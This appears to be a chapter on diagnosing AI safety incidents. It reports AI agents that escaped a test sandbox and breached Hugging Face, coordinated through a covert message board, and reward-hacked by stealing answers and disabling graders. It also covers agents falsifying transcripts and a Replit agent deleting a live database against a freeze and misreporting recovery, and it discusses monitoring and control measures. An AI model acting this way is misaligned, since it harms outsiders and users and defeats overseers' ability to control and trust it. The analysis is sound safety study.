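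The launch decision and the combination of changes remain unclassified. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it separately.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday its staff could see a problem, and that night they changed the model's system prompt. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The recovery doesn't show which change caused the problem, because the rollback removed the new feedback signal, the memory changes and the recent data together. OpenAI's planned fixes are more informative. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction changes the objective, and testing for sycophancy before launch improves oversight. These fixes match the incident's main and contributing classes, but they are evidence only of what OpenAI believed had gone wrong.

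### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running an internal test called ExploitGym, which evaluates whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses, and no product in use was involved. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but agents based on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had left out safeguards that its products have.

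The evidence comes mainly from reports published on 26 August. OpenAI published a longer technical report alongside its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and published the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

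In each ExploitGym task, an agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. Some found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and flaws in that store also gave them a route to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents entered Hugging Face's systems and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data.

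METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

#### Was it an accident?

Hugging Face's security staff would reasonably record this as a break-in by outsiders. From OpenAI's perspective it was an accident, because no person ordered the attack and the agents had been assigned other targets.

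The incident would be a case of accepted harm if OpenAI had foreseen the danger and gone ahead anyway. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July, after heavy agent activity made it fail, and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The leaders handling that response didn't understand the significance of the messages between agents. On this evidence, OpenAI missed the danger, but an email from someone who predicted the attack and still approved resuming the evaluations would change the classification.

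#### Which objective was wrong?

This incident has two objectives, the reward that shaped the models in training and the score in the evaluation.

Training had already rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to rebuild a software library it couldn't see. It used a flaw in the set-up to reach the hidden original, copied it and received a positive reward. OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning models had written during training and found that such cheating became more frequent over the runs that contributed to the incident. A perfect learner would have cheated too, because the reward depended on matching the original, not on how the agent did it.

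The evaluation gave agents another reason to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), and some tasks may have no solution. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among those 198. An agent given an impossible task can pass only by cheating, and agents got no credit for reporting that a task was broken.

A perfect learner would probably not have attacked Hugging Face, so plain reward hacking may not fully explain the case. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They kept going because they had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check whether they had found the flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, and the attack gained them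 nothing.

The objectives therefore explain the cheating, while the agents' false belief about the scorer helps explain why it reached another company. Under the rule for main classes, the main class is reward hacking, because the agents would still have cheated on the test if OpenAI had corrected only that belief.

#### What the agents were after

The investigators emphasise different motives. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by learning how the scorer worked rather than by stealing answers. "Motive" here means the purposes that appear in the agents' written reasoning and messages.

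Reward hacking is the main class on both readings, but the fixes differ. Hiding the answers better would help if the agents were trying to steal them, but would do little if they already had an answer and were trying to find out how the scorer would judge it. METR's reading fits the sequence of events better because the agents had the flags before the attack began, and OpenAI's summary confirms this for many of them.

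METR's evidence has limits. Its team worked at OpenAI for six days and collected about 1,300 transcripts. These were so long that the investigators used AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe the agents' reading as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained passages the agents had falsified, though METR saw this only on a small scale.

The Decoder reported that METR had earlier urged companies to ask what motives drove serious incidents and how training produced them. In its own investigation, METR could address only the motives, because the earlier incidents in training were out of scope. The evidence that training reinforced cheating therefore comes only from OpenAI.

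#### Contributing classes

Side effects contributed because the agents damaged a company that had no part in the test, and their score did not account for that harm. Cheating inside the test environment would have spoiled a measurement without harming an outsider. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software. This suggests that the designer's unstated limits mattered a great deal, although the evidence comes from an evaluation that OpenAI built after the incident.

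A scalable oversight problem also contributed. OpenAI already used automated monitors to check models' written reasoning for misbehaviour on many training runs, but it did not use them on these evaluations. According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI has since improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the monitors it had in early July might have caught less.

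Another weakness in the case for oversight is that the class covers checks that take too many resources to run often, and OpenAI evidently had the resources to run these monitors elsewhere. The June alert fits the class even less well, because staff received the warning, investigated it and let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on such missed signals, which belong under organisational causes.

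It is doubtful that the incident should also be classified as distributional shift. OpenAI argues that the message board put the models in a situation unlike their usual training, where agents cooperate through a tool that the company provides. But OpenAI also found that some agents had used improvised channels during training and that training had reinforced the habit. The main research model had trained while an earlier message board existed. A situation isn't very unfamiliar to a model that has met it in training and gained from it. The false belief about the scorer fits distributional shift somewhat better, because it came from a mismatch between the published test and the one OpenAI ran.

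Unsafe exploration fits the events of May better than those of July. On 8 May, an agent in a training run couldn't open files that its task required, so it tried to break through the package store to reach them. It was trying something dangerous while it was still learning. In July the agents also tried many things to see what would happen, but they were taking a test, which measures a model without training it further.

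#### Coordination and the final record

None of the five problems accounts for how the agents worked together, because each concerns a system with an objective, and nobody had written an objective for the group.

Some agents risked their own scores by running experiments to get information for the others. One agent acted as organiser and, during its active periods, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Another hesitated because its planned action looked unauthorised, but went ahead after a different agent posted a "GO" message with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. Other agents read the same board, described the activity as unethical and left.

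OpenAI thinks the agents' habit of cooperating spread from training that rewarded them for working together. This may explain why the agents were able and inclined to cooperate, but not why a doubtful plan gained support as it passed between them. An analyst can't discover that by studying one agent's reward. The incident doesn't fit neatly under Shah and colleagues' structural risks either, because one company ran every agent. The analyst should therefore list "coordination between agents" under what is left over and describe what happened.

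Weak containment explains how far the harm spread, so it belongs in the record, but not as the main class. Some readers would classify the incident mainly as a security failure. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the recent incidents. The experts may be right, and a sealed test environment would have protected Hugging Face, but the agents would still have tried to cheat inside it.

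A good record gives a reason for every class and marks the doubtful ones. Pairing each entry with a repair also helps, since an entry that suggests no repair may be too vague. OpenAI announced the repairs below after the incident.

| Place in the record | Entry | Matching repair |
|---|---|---|
| Main class | Reward hacking | Graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely |
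| Contributing class | Side effects | Training that teaches models to stay within their task and permissions, even when they come across exposed credentials |
| Contributing class | Scalable oversight | Monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations |
| Contributing class, doubtful | Distributional shift | General methods intended to work against unforeseen kinds of misbehaviour |
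| Left over | Coordination between agents | Training that teaches models to distrust unauthorised instructions |
| Left over | Weak containment | More isolated test environments and tighter control of internet access |
| Left over | Response to warnings | Clearer rules on who can stop a run, and a pause if staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false |

### An exercise: the uploaded lake file

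On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which set out a procedure for disclosing unexpected behaviour by its models, and released six reports. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI warned that the reports describe individual instances and don't show how often such behaviour occurs. The reports are still useful for practising diagnosis.

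According to OpenAI's summary of one incident, which IT-Online reproduced, a user asked an unreleased model for the names and identification numbers of lakes larger than 5,000,000 square metres. The model found the correct answer by running a program. Its instructions also asked for a citation from the browser, so it uploaded a file to the internet to cite, without asking the user first. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* adds that the upload worked but a later step failed.

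The sources differ on one fact. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that what appears to be the same case occurred in October 2025, during a test of how well a model could cite public data, and that the model couldn't find the information it needed. An analyst should record both versions and prefer OpenAI's until the full report resolves the difference.

Nobody wanted the agent to create its own source, so the behaviour was unintended. The written objective is unknown, because the summary includes the instruction but not the scoring rule. If the score depended on having a browser citation, a perfect learner would create a page to cite whenever it couldn't find one. A citation is a proxy for support from an independent source, and the agent's own upload provides no such support. The main class is provisionally reward hacking, even though the attempt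 failed.

Publishing the file is a side effect, which matters little for a list of lakes but would matter a lot for a medical file. Insufficient oversight probably contributed too. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* dates the discovery to 25 May 2026, about seven months after the October test.

Another of the six reports shows why the act alone doesn't determine the class. Several agents working together on a spreadsheet couldn't open one another's files, so they shared it through a public website, although their instructions allowed only local files. According to Mediafax, OpenAI traced part of the problem to a faulty file set-up. These agents also uploaded a file without permission, but they did it to finish the real task. If the score counted only the finished spreadsheet, the main class is side effects, because the upload harmed confidentiality, which the score didn't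 measure.

A third report is harder to classify. An unreleased model added unrelated instructions to the notes it wrote for continuing its work, including one to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI identified 27 such notes and, according to Mediafax, saw no obvious gain in reward that would explain them, so there is little reason to call this reward hacking. Nothing published so far suggests that a dangerous trial or an unfamiliar input caused them either. The analyst should record the case as unexplained and revisit it if OpenAI finds the cause.

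## Identifying side effects

Every objective leaves things out, and many omissions are harmless. To identify side effects, an analyst needs to know when a system is likely to damage what its objective omits.

### Why a system sacrifices what its objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose reward depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

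Two attributes are enough to show the problem. Suppose a cleaning robot works ten hours a week, spending *a* hours washing floors and *b* hours working slowly and carefully around the furniture, so a + b = 10. People's utility, a measure of how well off they are, is √a + √b, so each extra hour on either task helps less than the one before. The robot's reward depends only on *a*.

| Hours on floors (a) | Hours of care (b) | Utility (√a + √b) |
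|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The reward rises with every row. Utility also rises at first, so a designer who checks at five hours will find cleaner floors and happier people. But the robot continues because each further hour on floors still earns reward. At eight hours utility returns to its starting level, and at ten it is a quarter below that level.

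Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. The first is that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could still convert some of it into reward. In the example, *b* ends at zero.

The second result is that a fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes utility below any level one cares to name. This needs stronger assumptions:

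- People always prefer more of each attribute, and the reward rises with each attribute it counts.
- Every attribute uses up some of the limited resources.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the chosen level.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.
- The robot keeps pursuing the same objective until the reward approaches its maximum, or grows without limit.

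The cleaning example fails the fourth condition because hours of care can't go below zero, so utility never falls below 3.16. A real system may also stop much earlier. A robot that has to move one box is finished when the box arrives, and it gains nothing by breaking the vase if the route around it is just as short. An analyst therefore can't use the theorem to predict how much damage a particular system will do, but it does explain why good early results are weak evidence that an omission is safe.

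Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. If the robot could keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, a suitable reward would rise only when utility did. In the other remedy, people keep changing the objective to reward whatever they currently value most. At a = 2, a little more floor washing is worth twice as much as the same amount of care, so they should reward washing until a = 5. This remedy works only if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

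### Attempts to measure impact

The first remedy requires a robot to leave alone things that nobody has listed. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers proposed several general measures of impact that a designer could subtract from the reward as a penalty, but each fails in some cases.

The simplest measure, distance from the starting state, fails because it also makes the robot undo other people's changes.

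A better comparison is with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. Amodei and colleagues point out that "doing nothing" can be hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The result also depends on how the designer describes the world. A spinning fan counts as constantly changing if the description includes the position of its blades, but not if it includes only whether the fan is on.

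A side-effect penalty can reward damage if it compares the outcome with what would have happened had the system done nothing. Suppose a robot earns a reward for catching a falling vase. The vase would have broken had the robot done nothing, so the robot can reduce its penalty by smashing the vase after collecting the reward. Researchers call this offsetting. A designer can prevent it by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, but slow damage may then escape the penalty. For example, once a robot has left a tap running, doing nothing from then on leads to the same flood, so the flood may not be penalised.

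Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures which states the robot can still reach. For example, a room has six possible states if a box can stand in three places and a vase is either whole or broken. The robot can still reach all six after moving the box, because it can move the box back, but after breaking the vase it can no longer reach the three states in which the vase is whole. The full measure also accounts for how quickly the robot can reach each state.

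A real office has far too many states to list, and counting them equally gives a scratch on the wall the same weight as a lost medical record. Measuring side effects by which states remain reachable also largely leaves out harm that someone can undo. For example, if a robot locks a person in a cupboard for an hour and then opens the door, every later state may still be reachable.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation in 2019. The designer gives the robot some extra goals, such as reaching the window or holding a cup, and penalises any action that changes how well the robot could achieve them, compared with doing nothing. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, which discourages the robot from acquiring power it doesn't need. But the penalty depends only on changes in the robot's abilities, so the robot may not be penalised for deleting records that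 none of its goals require. The weight of the penalty is also difficult to set, because a high weight can stop the robot from working and a low one permits damage.

### Side effects as externalities

All these measures count changes, even ones that everyone welcomes and there is no reason to prevent. But people care about harm, and Amodei and colleagues suggest that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities. Economists use this term for harms that an activity imposes on people outside it. For example, a factory's accounts may leave out the smoke its neighbours breathe, much as the robot's reward leaves out the vase.

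On this reading, the analyst should ask who was harmed and whether the task justified the harm. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, write that saving someone's life justifies knocking over a vase but not an inhabited building. They compare such choices to disputes over industrial pollution, which people also find hard to settle.

Unlike an externality, which falls on outsiders, a side effect can also harm the person who assigned the task. For those cases, a closer comparison is the incomplete contract that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention. Such a contract can't cover every circumstance, and one party loses something the contract didn't mention.

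### Tests of language model agents

Recent tests of AI agents mostly check whether the agent made changes the user hadn't authorised or caused a harm the researchers had specified, rather than using a general measure of impact.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced SABENCH, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers wrote a list of permitted changes. A program compares the agent's changes with that list, allowing for minor bookkeeping, and separately checks whether the agent reached the goal. In one task, a user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage. The agent fails if it also comments on the linked internal ticket.

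Eleven models attempted every task once, and 15.2% of the runs included an unauthorised change. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both reached the goal in over 85% of runs.

Many of these failures aren't side effects in the sense of the 2016 list. The highest rate, 38.8%, came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked what the user meant before changing anything. On tasks with look-alike targets, the agent made an unauthorised change in 7.8% of runs, typically by acting on the wrong item. In both cases, the agent has usually misunderstood the request. Failures on two other groups of tasks are closer to side effects. Agents made unauthorised changes in 11.0% of runs on tasks likely to prompt extra work, and in 6.5% of runs on tasks where an action could have further effects, for example when moving a meeting led to unrequested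 invitations to outside partners.

The ambiguous tasks also affect the paper's main comparison. Of the runs counted as reaching the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change, but this includes ambiguous tasks, which have no goal and count as successes automatically. Without them the figure is 4.1%. SABENCH measures whether a change was authorised, not whether it did harm, and some users might welcome an unauthorised change such as a comment on the ticket.

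*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents for specific damage. In one task, the agent has to write a script that appends a second file to a first and doesn't add the same text again if run twice. One agent met this requirement by emptying the second file, which the user had not asked it to change. This resembles the broken vase because emptying the file is an easy way to finish the task and the test of success doesn't cover that file.

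Four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 95.1% of the tasks on average, but only 37.0% without the specified harm. These figures don't show how often coding agents do damage in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues reworded harmless tasks until a weaker agent completed one and caused harm, then kept the 150 highest-rated cases out of 1,046. They adapted the approach from *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones and colleagues, 2026), which searches for harmless instructions that lead computer-using agents to cause harm, whether or not they finish the task. People who reviewed 25 of the 150 cases judged 84% of those valid, so some of the recorded harm is open to dispute.

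Both sets of tests are more useful to an analyst than a single impact score, because a failed run shows what the agent changed. However, someone has to specify the permissions or the harm for each task.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Its founder, Jason Lemkin, was building an app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs code from instructions in ordinary language. By SaaStr's account, the database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data.

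Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" (Fortune, 2025). Programmers usually try out changes on a development database, separate from the production database that customers use. SaaStr reports that its app had only one database for both purposes.

Secondary accounts need checking against these sources. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a machine-written summary, refers to permanent data loss, but both SaaStr and Fortune report that Lemkin recovered the data.

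The agent's own explanation is weak evidence too. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* describes screenshots in which the agent said it had made a "catastrophic error in judgment", and Fortune reports that it also said it had panicked. A language model can produce a plausible explanation without a reliable record of what caused its behaviour, and this agent had just been wrong about restoring the data. Lemkin later told Fortune he should have challenged what it told him.

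#### Side effect, misreading or permission?

At least three explanations fit the deletion, and more than one may be true. Different evidence would support each.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect | The command helped with the task, and the training reward didn't count lost data | The reward already penalised such losses heavily | Possible, but the reward is unknown |
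| Instruction misread | The agent's notes misstate the freeze, or the warnings were missing from the text it was working from | The agent restated the freeze correctly just before the deletion | Unresolved |
| Permission wrongly granted | The agent could delete live data although its task didn't require that | The agent broke through a working restriction | Strong, from SaaStr's account and Replit's repairs |

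The eleven warnings make a misreading less likely, but they don't rule it out. Lemkin had been working with the agent for over 100 hours, and a model can lose track of an instruction in a long exchange. An agent might also take a "code freeze" to cover the program but not the data. Fortune describes a broader "code and action freeze", but The Stack notes that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

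The warnings don't rule out a side effect either. A user's instruction isn't the objective function, which was used earlier, in training. If training rewarded working apps and didn't penalise breaking a freeze, the agent could have understood the ban and still deleted the data to get the app working.

The permission explains how the command could reach live data, but not why the agent issued it. Replit has since separated the two databases, and according to its documentation, the agent can now view production data for most apps only through a read-only copy. This change would limit the damage under any of the three explanations, so its success can't show which was right.

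Replit could learn more by running the agent repeatedly on a copy of the project and changing one condition at a time. If the deletions stopped when the freeze instruction appeared immediately before the agent's next step, the likely cause would be a lost or misread instruction. If they stopped when the database was labelled "live", the agent had probably mistaken it for a test copy, which is a false belief about its situation. If the agent correctly stated that the freeze was in force and the database was live, but still deleted the data to finish its task, the evidence for a side effect would be much stronger. Retraining the agent with a penalty for lost data would then test that diagnosis directly.

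Until someone publishes such evidence, the main class should be "side effects, provisional", and the shared database should be listed under what is left over. This classification assumes that Replit hadn't knowingly accepted the risk. The record should include the recovery of the data, which reduces the harm but doesn't change the class. Lemkin also complained that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and reports. This needs a separate entry because it may have made the work look successful when it wasn't.

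## Identifying reward hacking

The fake data and reports in the Replit case may be reward hacking, if faked work earned the agent a high score. To confirm this, an analyst has to compare the score with the real result. Mathematical work on proxies helps explain why the two can differ.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define hacking by comparing policies. A policy is a rule for behaviour that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Let J_proxy(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average under the designer's formula, and J_true(π) the total it would earn under a formula that captured everything the designer wants. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

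J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In other words, changing from π to π′ raises the score and makes the real result worse.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0. The owner would prefer the two rooms, so this proxy is hackable. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable as long as the robot's only options for each room are to clean it or not. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but switching to a higher-scoring choice never leaves the owner worse off.

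That guarantee no longer holds once the robot can act at random. Always cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic nine times in ten, scores 0.9 but is worth 1.9. The first policy therefore gets the higher proxy score even though it is worth less to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose among all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This is because average reward is a sum weighted by how often the system takes each action in each situation. Small changes in the system's action probabilities can shift those frequencies in any direction, and unless one of those conditions holds, some shift raises one reward's sum and lowers the other's.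 Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't change this result. If the system is restricted to a finite list of policies, some unhackable proxy other than a copy of the true reward always exists, although the designer still has to find it.

Nearly every real proxy is therefore hackable, so an analyst learns nothing about a particular incident from hackability alone. Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", because the definition includes policies that training would never reach. For example, a dishwashing reward is hackable because a robot that solved climate change instead would score badly and do enormous good. This is not a practical concern, because a robot won't discover how to solve climate change while it learns to wash plates. Designers have to limit either what the system can do or how strongly training optimises the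 score.

The formal definition is also broader than the reward hacking category in the five problems. The true reward includes everything the designer cares about, so the definition covers side effects such as the broken vase.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition closer to diagnosis because it compares the system with a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than it was under that policy. In a traffic example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when people drive normally, but a policy trained on average speed earned a lower true reward than human drivers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues.

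When analysing an incident, the base policy can be the previous version of the system, as with the GPT-4o update. But this comparison can miss some reward hacking. A new coding agent might fake one result in twenty but solve many more of the other tasks than its predecessor did. Its overall true reward may then be higher, so it would pass the test even though its users still receive faked results.

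### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

Goodhart's law predicts that a proxy becomes less reliable as a learning system optimises it, but not how quickly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the rate for language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then use its scores as the reward. As training optimises those scores further, the answers eventually get worse, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimisation.

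Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable connections) in place of human judges, because asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much. They treated the model's scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on most of those labels to serve as proxies.

One way to optimise a proxy is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. A larger n pushes harder on the proxy and moves the chosen answers further from what the model would usually write. Gao and colleagues measured that movement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and used its square root, d. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The true reward followed the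 curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α sets how fast the reward rises at first and β sets how fast over-optimisation cancels the gain.

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward is 1.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. It then falls to 1.6 at d = 8 and to zero at d = 10. The proxy score typically keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score has no reason to stop at the peak.

These values make the arithmetic easy but are unrealistic for best-of-n sampling, where reaching d = 5 would take roughly 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 answers, where d is about 3.2. They had chosen the form of the curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results at larger n. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, d(α − β log d), and had to move further from the starting policy both to improve and to over-optimise.

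Gao and colleagues interpret the curves with four versions of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018:

- In the regressional version, the proxy equals true quality plus random noise, so choosing the highest score partly selects lucky noise. If the noise varies as much as quality does, and both follow a bell curve, only half of any gain in score is real.
- In the extremal version, the proxy works on ordinary answers and fails on unusual ones. A reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true beyond some length.
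- In the causal version, the proxy goes with quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
- In the adversarial version, the system actively manipulates the proxy.

Simple regressional noise slows the growth of true reward without reversing it, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mostly to the extremal version of Goodhart's law. They considered their GPT-3 series models too weak for adversarial behaviour, and cautioned that their curves might stop holding once models became capable of it. Coding agents now search for weaknesses in their graders. The 2022 curve is therefore a historical result about errors in learned reward models, and a poor basis for predicting how a current agent will behave.

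Later studies supported parts of the result and qualified others. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. The curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4's judgements served as the true reward, so overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't eliminate it and may have made it worse.

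More feedback and larger models do help. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a finding by Wolf and colleagues that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less than the last. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of preference comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the relationship were exactly proportional, 500 times as much data would raise the peak by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted the results almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studied reward models that are language models and found that larger reward models and larger policies were both associated with better results. It does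 not claim a universal law, partly because it tested only 16 configurations.

Optimising a proxy doesn't always make the true result improve and then decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that always adds the same constant to the true reward. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is right, so picking the highest score does no harm. The paper also credits Khalaf and colleagues (2025) with identifying four possible patterns: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. The survey summarises the same work differently, calling improvement followed by decline inevitable for a broad class of methods. Both summaries can be right only if the claim about that class holds under certain conditions. An analyst should therefore measure what happened to the true result, because a flawed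 proxy alone doesn't show that it got worse.

### Six sources of loopholes

Amodei and colleagues list six ways that a reward can become open to hacking:

- The system observes only part of what matters. The cleaning robot's camera shows some of the office, so the reward can depend only on the messes in view.
- The system is complicated. More code means more bugs, and a larger range of strategies makes it likelier that one of them exploits a bug.
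- The reward refers to an abstract idea, such as whether a room is tidy. A neural network may have to learn that idea, and some inputs fool neural networks.
- The designer chose a measure that goes with success only under ordinary conditions, as with the robot that poured bleach down the drain.
- The reward feeds on itself. An advertising system that shows popular adverts in larger type makes them more popular still, until the number of clicks no longer indicates which adverts are useful.
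- Some physical device or program has to compute the reward, and the system may be able to reach it. An agent that plays a board game could interfere with the sensor that counts its points, which researchers call wireheading. If a person provides the reward, the agent may have an incentive to coerce that person.

The entries on the list overlap, since Amodei and colleagues call self-reinforcing rewards a special case of Goodhart's law. The list is most useful as a guide to what an analyst should find out: what the sensors missed, what bugs the scoring program had, how the reward changed over time and whether the system had access to the scorer.

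### Comparing the score with an independent measure

The basic test is to compare the system's score with a measure of the same goal that training did not use. If the score rises while the independent measure falls or stays flat, reward hacking is a likely explanation. For the cleaning robot, someone could lift the rugs in a random sample of rooms and compare the amount of dirt underneath with the robot's score.

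Reward hacking is easier to identify in coding tasks, because researchers can hide some of the tests from the agent. *SpecBench* (2026) gives agents one set of visible tests and keeps another hidden. The hidden tests add no requirements and only check that the requested features work together. *SpecBench* describes one case in which an agent's program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. *Countdown-Code* (2026) applies the same idea during training by recording the true reward alongside the proxy, so researchers can see when the two diverge.

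The test also works when people or programs adjust a system's instructions instead of its training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports a case from Wahi (2026) in which a prompt change raised a model's score from 23.1% to 80.0% on a measure of how well its explanations matched the expected ones. The model had copied the expected wording, and it identified defects no more precisely than before.

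An independent measure can fail by sharing the score's errors, as when two graders both prefer long answers. It also stops being independent once developers use it to choose between versions, because they then keep whichever version happens to benefit from its errors. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* acknowledges a similar problem, because the same learned evaluator helped select the versions it assessed.

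Amodei and colleagues also proposed "trip wires", which are loopholes that a designer plants and monitors. If an agent uses one, the designer learns that it will exploit a flaw when it finds one. But a capable agent may recognise the trap and cheat elsewhere, so an unused trip wire doesn't show that the agent won't exploit other flaws.

### Measured rates in coding and research agents

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) examined OpenAI's o3 on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks, and RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In one case, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The program found the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and disabled the timing check, so it appeared to run almost instantly.

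METR found these cases in two ways. On RE-Bench, staff inspected unusually high scores and then read every run of the affected tasks. On HCAST, where many tasks are scored only as pass or fail, a language model flagged suspicious runs for people to review. METR compared the two methods on runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods caught the same two cases, the language model caught two more, and the search for high scores caught one other. Either method alone would have undercounted, and both may have missed further cases.

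Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench tasks as on HCAST tasks. METR suggests this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, though those tasks may also have been harder. Telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared models from several developers on tasks that involve tools. Some models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, tried to change the constraints of a task to succeed, especially on harder versions.

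Anthropic has tested its Claude models on tasks with no honest solution. The figures below for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview system card, which is Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks.

| Test | Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| METR, all HCAST tasks | o3 (early version) | 0.7% of runs |
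| METR, one RE-Bench task | o3 (early version) | Every run |
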